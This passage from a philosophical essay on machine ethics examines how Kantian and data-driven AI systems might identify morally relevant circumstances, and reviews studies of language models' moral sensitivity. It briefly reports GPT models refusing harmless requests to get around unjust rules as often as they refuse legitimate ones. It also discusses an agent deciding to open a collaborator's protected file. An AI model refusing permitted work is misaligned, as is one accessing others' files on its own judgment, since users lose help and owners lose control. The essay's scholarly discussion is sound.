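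A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot could recognise the context only by picking out relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking", and held that there is no limit in advance on what could turn out to be relevant. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers these objections only superficially related to the original puzzle about axioms. That may be right, but anyone writing a maxim still has to decide which circumstances are relevant.

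Fodor also showed that the assumption that most things stay the same depends on choosing the right vocabulary. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Someone can evade a ban on proper names in a similar way, by defining "Doe-need" as a shortage of money suffered by someone called John Doe and then adopting the maxim "When in Doe-need, make a false promise". A program that treats "Doe-need" as a basic term will find no proper name in the maxim.

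Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagines a robot whose only moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower because it belongs to someone else. But when told to turn until it faces the tower and then go straight, it drives into the cans. "Going straight" and "knocking down the red tower" describe the same act here, just as "moving an arm" and "poisoning a household" can, but the robot applies its rule only to the second description.

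The programmer can add a rule about driving into towers, but the red tower may be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower may topple into it, and a robot that checks every such possibility may never move. An operator could also lie, claiming that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the tower's owner has just given it away. If the programmer makes the robot ignore anyone who gives a forbidden order, it will also ignore people who forgot which tower was which. These problems arise even though the robot applies its one rule perfectly, so the fault must lie in the description of the situation to which the rule is applied.

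Changing the moral theory does not remove the difficulty. Beavers (2011) argues in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* that Kantian and utilitarian designs both face a moral frame problem. A utilitarian robot has to decide which of its act's countless effects are worth predicting, even though it need not choose among descriptions of the act.

Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* that the frame problem supports two claims. The first is that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality, and the second is that people can master morality without such a system. The second claim is more secure, since people handle cups, spoons and promises every day without a complete set of rules. But it lends only limited support to the first. Children master their native language without being able to state its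 grammar, yet the grammar may be quite regular. Morality could likewise have a complete set of principles that nobody uses, as McKeever and Ridge think. Whether such principles exist hardly matters to an engineer, because nobody has written them down.

### Conclusions that new facts overturn

New facts can overturn a moral conclusion, as in Dancy's pain sequence, but ordinary logic does not allow this. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, and have developed "non-monotonic" logics for it, in which a new fact can remove an old conclusion. In answer set programming, a common method of this kind, a programmer could write:

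wrong(X) ← lie(X), not excused(X)

Here "not excused(X)" means that the program cannot prove that X is excused. If its only fact is that the householder lied, it derives that the lie was wrong. If we add the fact that a murderer was asking and a rule that this excuses a lie, it no longer derives that conclusion.

A programmer can avoid the logical difficulty by stating that lies are wrong, other things being equal, and adding exceptions later without contradiction. The rule resembles Holton's "that's it" clause, except that it depends on what the program can derive rather than on the facts. So if nobody has written a rule about murderers, the program will classify the householder's lie to the murderer as wrong.

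A Kantian machine also needs a way to handle conflicting rules, such as one against lying and one in favour of saving lives. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) mentions a formalisation, in answer set programming, of both Kant's imperative and the objection of Benjamin Constant, whose criticism led Kant to discuss the murderer at the door. Wright's *Rightful Machines* also proposes answer set programming for conflicts of duty in machines such as self-driving cars, but takes the standard from justice and law rather than ethics. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* adds that a logic of law should expose conflicts rather than work around them, so that people can explicitly qualify the duties involved. This is sensible for statutes, which a legislature can amend, but the householder has to decide on the qualification himself before he answers the murderer.

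### Powers's Kantian machine

The philosopher Thomas Powers saw much of this before anyone had built a program to run the universal law test. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three views of how the categorical imperative works, each requiring a different kind of logic.

On the first view, "mere consistency", a machine deduces what to do from the facts and a consistency test on maxims. Powers had already noted in an earlier version, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), that this test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. "Make a false promise when short of money" contains no contradiction until someone adds facts about how promises work. Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. Singh's convention of trust and Olson's assumption that a single false promise destroys all belief in promises are buttressing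 rules.

The second view, "commonsense practical reasoning", allows such rules to have exceptions. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, explains why Powers thought Kant needed them. To show that suicide out of self-love cannot become a universal law, Kant adds the premise that the purpose of self-love is to further life. This premise holds in general, but it does not cover someone who dies to save the people she loves, and even Kant might have allowed that. Such a counterexample refutes the premise as an exceptionless rule but not as a rule of thumb. To reason with rules of thumb, the machine would need a non-monotonic logic. Olson's assumption about promises would also be much more plausible as a rule of thumb.

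The third view, "coherency", likens moral deliberation to belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. The usual advice is to give up as little as possible. Suppose the householder is committed to telling the truth and to protecting his guests when the murderer knocks. Consistency requires him to revise one commitment but does not determine which. Theories of belief revision commonly handle this by ranking beliefs according to how reluctant we are to give them up, and the householder would have to supply the ranking himself.

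According to McDonald, Powers draws on Silber, Rawls and O'Neill to make the point that Kant supplements the universal law test with further principles of moral reasoning. A machine built on any of their accounts of circumstances would need more than that test. Rawls's procedure, for example, requires an account of human needs. Powers also doubted that principles with exceptions would be easy to compute. He only sketched his three designs, and Lindner and Bentzen observed in 2018 that he had not formalised any of them in detail.

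### McDonald's appeal to insight

If the missing principle is the Humanity formula, a machine has to recognise persons and detect when someone is treating them merely as means. McDonald argues that both take "ethical insight". He is criticising the proposal by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in which neural networks would supply the facts to which logical principles are applied. He argues that even if perfect recognition software could tell humans from everything else, philosophers disagree about what a person is, and the answer may not be a descriptive fact. If it is not, a network that supplies only facts cannot provide the answer.

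McDonald also describes a policy that he thinks would satisfy all three of their principles. Everyone owns a self-driving car and agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may veer towards pedestrians if they are fewer than its passengers. Everyone could follow this policy, it saves the most lives, and everyone has consented. He says it is still wrong, because it treats the pedestrians only as a means to saving the passengers.

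That verdict is open to question. The car swerves to avoid a crash, and it would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty. The pedestrians' deaths do not help to save anyone, so they are not means on Lindner and Bentzen's narrow definition, though they are on the broad one. The policy may be wrong for some other reason, but the example shows that the judgement is hard for people too.

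McDonald doubted in 2022 that machines could judge what it is rational to believe, or imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. Language models can now describe such a world on request, so this part of his case is out of date. His appeal to insight does not depend on it, but "insight" names the ability to make these judgements, and McDonald does not explain how people acquire that ability in a way that would show why a machine could not.

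### Practice in place of rules

People usually pick out relevant circumstances without consulting a rule. Kant thought that examples sharpen people's judgement, and a child learns from many cases what counts as deceiving someone, long before she can define deception. If practice can produce this skill, the regress of rules is an objection to machines that work entirely by explicit rules, but not to a machine that learns from examples. Such a machine need not explain or even resemble human thought. The opening of the 2011 reprint of Powers's article asks only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and suggests that many humans may do no better.

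This is a good answer to the regress, and it challenges McDonald's argument, but it is a weaker answer to the problem that anything might be relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the frame problem also arises for connectionist systems, which include neural networks. *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on reasoning about actions and related their errors to old problems in logic-based AI: keeping track of what an action leaves unchanged, working out its indirect effects and listing its preconditions. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long overtaken, so the result is evidence that training does not automatically remove these problems, but not that current models still have them.

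People make such errors too. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the results of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do. So it seems unfair to demand perfection from a machine. Fodor answered that human limits do not explain how people decide what to ignore. An engineer could manage without that explanation if the machine ignored the right things, but someone would have to check that it did.

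Checking whether a machine recognises the morally relevant circumstances is difficult for the same reason that writing the rules was. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that current evaluations of moral reasoning in language models have no general method for identifying morally relevant features and cover only those their designers anticipated. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, recommends developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices they will operate in. But in a town where every mother binds her daughter's feet, a machine could learn the local practice perfectly, and testers who grew up there might never think to ask it about the girls' pain.

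## Learning which circumstances matter from people and data

Some researchers try to learn which circumstances are relevant from people's judgements about particular cases, instead of writing rules to pick them out. They ask ethicists or the public, or rely on the vast amount of text used to train language models.

### Asking ethicists

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth (2014), a program that derives an ethical principle through a dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no list of relevant features. The ethicist describes a case with two options, scores how far each option satisfies or violates the duties at stake, and says which option is right. The program then searches for the most general principle that fits every verdict so far.

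Hooker and Kim describe one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses to take a prescribed medicine at the set time. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. Each option has three scores, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). Following two medical ethicists, the Andersons hold that the system should not notify the overseer.

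Suppose an ethicist now enters a second case with the same scores but says that the system should notify. No principle based only on these scores can fit both verdicts, so GenEth flags the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to explain how the cases differ. The ethicist might answer that the second patient had a fever and was confused, and the program would then add a feature for whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The principle that the Andersons' software reached for health care contains this condition. A system following that principle should challenge a patient's decision when the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or lose a large benefit.

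This is a good way to build a list, because nobody has to foresee every exception. However, a contradiction shows that a feature is missing, but not which one. If the first patient refused on a Monday and the second on a Tuesday, adding the day of the week would remove the contradiction just as well. GenEth relies on the ethicist to know that the fever matters and the day doesn't. It also won't prompt for a feature that never changes the ethicist's verdicts. For example, an ethicist who approved of every foot-binding, painful or not, would never give the program two cases that conflicted over pain.

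The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. Hooker and Kim doubt the value of such agreement because irrelevant cues can sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim see little evidence that professionals do better. They also object that the program cannot help where ethicists disagree.

Their other objection is that the score for violating autonomy would have to change with the number of people who benefit. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by framing a manager for fraud. If the benefits add up to 10,000, violating the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 for the system to forbid this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a serious problem for any system that adds up its scores, but less of a problem for the health care principle,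 which sets a separate condition on autonomy that no amount of benefit can cancel.

### Asking the public about kidneys

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and their colleagues instead asked the public which circumstances matter. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a program looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Sometimes several sets of swaps allow the same number. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, which Rachel Freedman wrote with Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and others, uses public opinion to break these ties.

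The team first asked people which characteristics of patients should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. From the answers, they chose age, drinking habits before the illness, and other health problems. They gave each characteristic two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients. Other participants then chose between pairs of these patients, and the team used the choices to estimate a weight for each patient profile.

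Asking what should *not* count improves on GenEth, which collects only features that someone thinks matter. But the answers establish only what people believe is relevant, and some of those beliefs are open to dispute. Many people think that a patient's past drinking should count against them, while others regard alcoholism as an illness like any other. A hospital can't work out which side is right from a survey of how many people take each.

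People's answers also vary over time. In a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, participants answered the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changed their answers to controversial questions around 10–18% of the time. In the book *Moral AI* (2024), Jana Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer suggest modelling what people would say if they were better informed and less biased. That would improve on raw opinion, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias. A modeller who corrects for the influence of a patient's race, for example, must already hold that race is irrelevant.

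### Whether people universalise

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether ordinary people use something like Kant's test. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of psychological research on moral agreement, describes the study's scenario, in which someone who fishes in a lake could start using a new kind of hook. If only a few people use it, they catch more fish and nobody suffers, but if enough people do, the fish population collapses.

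The experimenters varied how many other people wanted to use the hook. Adults and children judged its use more harshly when many people wanted to use it, even though one person's fishing would do no damage. Levine and colleagues conclude that in unfamiliar situations people adopt the rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them.

This is closer to Mill's version of the test than to Kant's, because the participants are judging outcomes, not looking for a contradiction. The dependence on numbers also seems much less odd here than it did in the case of the father, where whether he may lie to a lender depended on how many other children were ill. The harm from using the hook comes from the total catch, so it seems reasonable that whether someone may use it should depend on how many others want to. The number of people who would do the same is therefore relevant in some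 cases and not in others.

The experiment does not show how people choose a description of the act, because Levine and colleagues described it to their participants as using the new hook. A fisherman who wanted an excuse could instead describe it as using the hook as someone born on 29 February, which hardly anyone else would be interested in doing.

### Approximating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest how an AI system might use universalisation among other methods. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can work that out for every decision, a system should choose among approximations that need less information and time. It can consult the people concerned, simulate a negotiation between them, imagine everyone acting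 on a rule, or follow an existing rule.

They state the choice as a formula. The system should pick the method *m* that maximises the expected value of

∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ).

xₘ is the arrangement that method *m* leads to, and Δuᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it compared with not cooperating. The formula multiplies everyone's gains together, which favours arrangements that benefit everybody over ones that give most of the benefit to one person. C is the amount of resources the method uses, such as computing time.

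In one of their cases, an AI agent needs a protected file belonging to a collaborator whom nobody can reach. The agent can obey the rule "leave other people's files alone" or simulate a negotiation. Suppose, with invented figures, that we score each option by multiplying the two parties' gains, then subtracting 0.1 for obeying the rule or 2 for simulating a negotiation. Obeying the rule gives both parties a gain of 1, so it scores 1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the simulation shows that the collaborator would be glad for the agent to open the file because they share a deadline, the gains might be 3 and 2, for a score of 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. On an ordinary day, the simulation would only confirm the rule, for a score of 1 × 1 − 2 = −1. The agent should therefore follow the rule on ordinary days and simulate a negotiation when there is a shared deadline.

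On this account, a circumstance is relevant if it changes what the affected people stand to gain. The deadline is relevant, and so is the neighbours' consent in another of their examples. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement will stop the party, while a system that takes the rule's purpose into account could allow it.

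The agent has to choose a method before it has used one, so Fodor's question of when to stop thinking also applies to when to start. The agent will go to the trouble of a negotiation only if it suspects that the case is unusual, and to suspect that, it must already have noticed the deadline.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models different instructions for 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. In the hard half, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved, while in the easy half, the rule and a simulated negotiation led to the same answer. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always correct but produced the most text. Models told to choose their own method came in between, and that instruction helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

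An answer counted as correct if it matched the one the researchers had assigned, based on what they thought the parties would agree to. The researchers also stated the benefits and harms in each case. The experiment therefore shows that models can use relevant facts to justify an exception when someone has supplied those facts.

### Transformers in place of practical judgement

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes that language models could write the maxims for Kant's test. Sanwoolu accepts that these systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no free will and do not act from duty, but argues that they can still follow his principles. A child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it likewise follows a moral principle she does not yet understand.

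Sanwoolu adopts Vaccarino Bremner's idea that reflective judgement revises maxims. For example, someone forced to promise another person $5,000 would revise her maxim of keeping promises to allow breaking those made under duress, and then test the new maxim. A machine that could do the same would not need a list of relevant circumstances.

Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, can pick out which circumstances matter through a mechanism called self-attention. For each word in a text, the network calculates how much weight to give every other word when representing that word's meaning. In "Speak no lies", "speak" shows that "lies" means falsehoods, while in "He lies down", "down" shows that it means reclines. Sanwoolu compares this with Kant's account of judgement as placing a particular thing under the right general concept, and concludes that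 transformers have a functional equivalent of practical judgement.

The comparison shows that transformers are sensitive to context, but a word can affect the meaning of a sentence without affecting what anyone ought to do. In "The borrower, who was born on 29 February, lied to the lender", a reader needs the date to understand the sentence but can ignore it when judging the lie. Self-attention gives weight to whatever helped the network produce the right output in training. Whether this includes the morally relevant facts depends on the training, so the only way to find out is to test the particular model.

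### One oven and four maxims

Sanwoolu tried the idea on Google's Gemini in 2024. Harry baked bread in an inefficient oven, and Sanwoolu asked Gemini to state the maxim of his action as a Kantian would and to say whether it could be universalised. Sanwoolu then asked whether there were other possible maxims. Gemini produced four in all:

| Maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, even though it wastes energy | Fails |
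| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Probably fails |
| Use this oven because I can't afford a better one | Could pass or fail, depending on the wording |
| Use this oven just this once, and work towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu had not told Gemini that Harry was poor, or that he meant to buy a better oven one day. Gemini made up these circumstances, and they changed the verdict. Sanwoolu still sees the third maxim as a sign of sensitivity to a relevant fact, Harry's poverty, while stressing that Gemini only simulates moral judgement.

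The exchange therefore repeats Anscombe's problem. Harry baked one loaf, and whether he did wrong depends on which of four descriptions we test. The difficulty is in choosing among the descriptions, not in producing them. O'Neill would have us find out which maxim Harry acted on, and Timmons whether he really had an alternative. Either way, the next step would have been to ask about Harry, but Gemini's responses included no such question.

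Gemini's reasoning about the first maxim was also weak. Its objection to universal use of inefficient appliances rested on the consequences, which were depleted resources and environmental harm. On the practical reading, Harry's goal is to have bread, and he could keep baking it for a long time in a world of inefficient ovens. Sanwoolu's better argument is that Harry can't will a world that has used up resources he will need.

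A single conversation with a 2024 model is weak evidence of what language models can do. Sanwoolu proposes training them by having them observe how a Kantian agent behaves and infer the values behind that behaviour. Singh also suggested using machine learning to select the facts for a maxim. A model trained like this might well respond with a question about Harry's income. However, the people who chose its examples would first have to decide whose behaviour was properly Kantian, and they would need their own view of which circumstances mattered.

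### Finding relevant features among irrelevant ones

A fairer test gives a model a full description of a case, including details that don't matter, and checks which details it picks out as relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests skip this step. The test writers remove details such as the weather and use words like "steal" and "lie", so the model doesn't have to work out what is morally at stake.

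Their first experiment used 12 cases from earlier publications. Six language models and a group of lay people listed the relevant features of each case, weighed them and reached a conclusion. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. The judges preferred four of the models to the lay people at identifying the relevant features. The published estimates imply that GPT-4o, the best of these, had about a 58% chance of beating the human answer.

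For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that left out morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. This time, none of the models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 41% chance of winning a comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's model 47%. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

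The differences are modest and come from 12 cases, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case. The judges may also have responded to style. But the same models had done at least as well as people on the published cases, so the drop suggests that the choice of words and details in those cases had helped the models.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant material changes a model's verdict. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, which were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and placed them before unrelated moral questions. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run.

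On questions with a clear right answer, unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, would choose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Most of the drop came from adding any story at all, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did. The story's mood mattered more when models judged other people's conduct. Google's small Gemma model was 48 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant story than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one.

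Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them worse. However, three of the four main models were small, and the effects were weaker on the fourth, GPT-4.1. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is irrelevant takes judgement. They left out stories about a death in the family because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. Even a milder story, such as one about a roommate who never cleans, could arguably affect how much someone owes that roommate.

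### More recent models

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) found much better results with larger and newer models. They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case. The models then repeated the task with irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated conversation added.

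The researchers compared the lists using software that turns text into numbers and scores how similar two texts are in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Lists for the same case with and without the distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did much worse, and some of its scores were no higher than those for unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features the eight models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about.

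This is good evidence that irrelevant text no longer distracts strong models, but the measure could miss an important error. The software finds the closest match for each feature and averages the scores. Suppose a model lists ten features of a surgical case, then after a distraction rewords nine of them slightly and omits the patient's refusal of the operation. If the nine matches score 0.9 and the missing feature scores 0.5, the average is 0.86, as high as the best models achieved. The researchers also note that a model which gave the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable.

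For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote lists of the points that a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover. When models discussed the dilemmas, they covered roughly 60–75% of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) thought this was an unfair comparison with the philosophers, because nobody had asked the models for a complete list. When they gave models the same task as the philosophers, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84–89% of what the philosophers had included.

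However, small models captured 81–86%, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.2 3B, which unpleasant stories had affected badly, captured 81%. A model can evidently list most of the relevant considerations and still be swayed by irrelevant ones when it decides. The test also favours long lists, because a model scores higher by including what the philosophers included. Timmons wanted a maxim to mention all and *only* the relevant features, and the 89% figure doesn't measure whether a model leaves out irrelevant ones.

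In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar writes that picking out the relevant features of a written case "basically seems solved", though he allows that the tests may be too easy. That is a fair reading of the 2026 results for strong models on written cases. But reducing a real situation to a few hundred words already involves deciding what to mention, and Lazar agrees that this selection is most of the task.

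A model may also recognise a circumstance without acting on it. Lazar describes a study in which he and two colleagues asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience, much as the hospital made no difference to the verdict on Singh's drone. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames the way companies train their models, not a lack of ability.

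### Agreeing with people and being right

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorised the usual answers would perform well until it was given an unusual case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) highlights one difficulty that Haas and colleagues raise, which is that a moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, much as Dancy's holism implies.

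Competence in this sense still assumes that someone knows which considerations are relevant. GenEth's ethicists, the kidney survey's participants and the philosophers behind *MoReBench* all gave their own views. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues compared each model with itself instead of a human standard, but a model can be consistently wrong.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Mathematicians can expose that mistake by dividing by a half, but no example that simple will show someone that a patient's past drinking is irrelevant to who gets a kidney.

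Lazar asks whether a model's response is reasonable rather than right, meaning that it is well argued and falls within the range a society finds acceptable. This standard suits a society whose members disagree about deep moral questions but can still live together. It is a poor standard for a town where every mother binds her daughter's feet, because the practice falls well within the range that town finds acceptable.

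Agreement is still some evidence that a judgment is right, especially when people with different upbringings and theories reach it independently. Kantians, utilitarians and people with no theory agree that a birthday does not excuse fraud. Agreement is much weaker evidence among people who all learned the same custom from their parents.

Disagreement between models and philosophers may be more useful. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 cases in which a model listed a consideration that the philosophers had left out, and 2,542 in which a model left out one that the philosophers had listed. The count does not show that the models' additions were relevant, so somebody has to read them and decide. But people can often see that a consideration matters once someone mentions it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. A language model has usually been trained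 on a much wider range of writing than the mother's neighbours have read, including what the Chinese reformers wrote against foot-binding. It could prompt her to consider how far her daughter will be able to walk, which nobody in the town has asked, and she would have to decide whether the answer matters.
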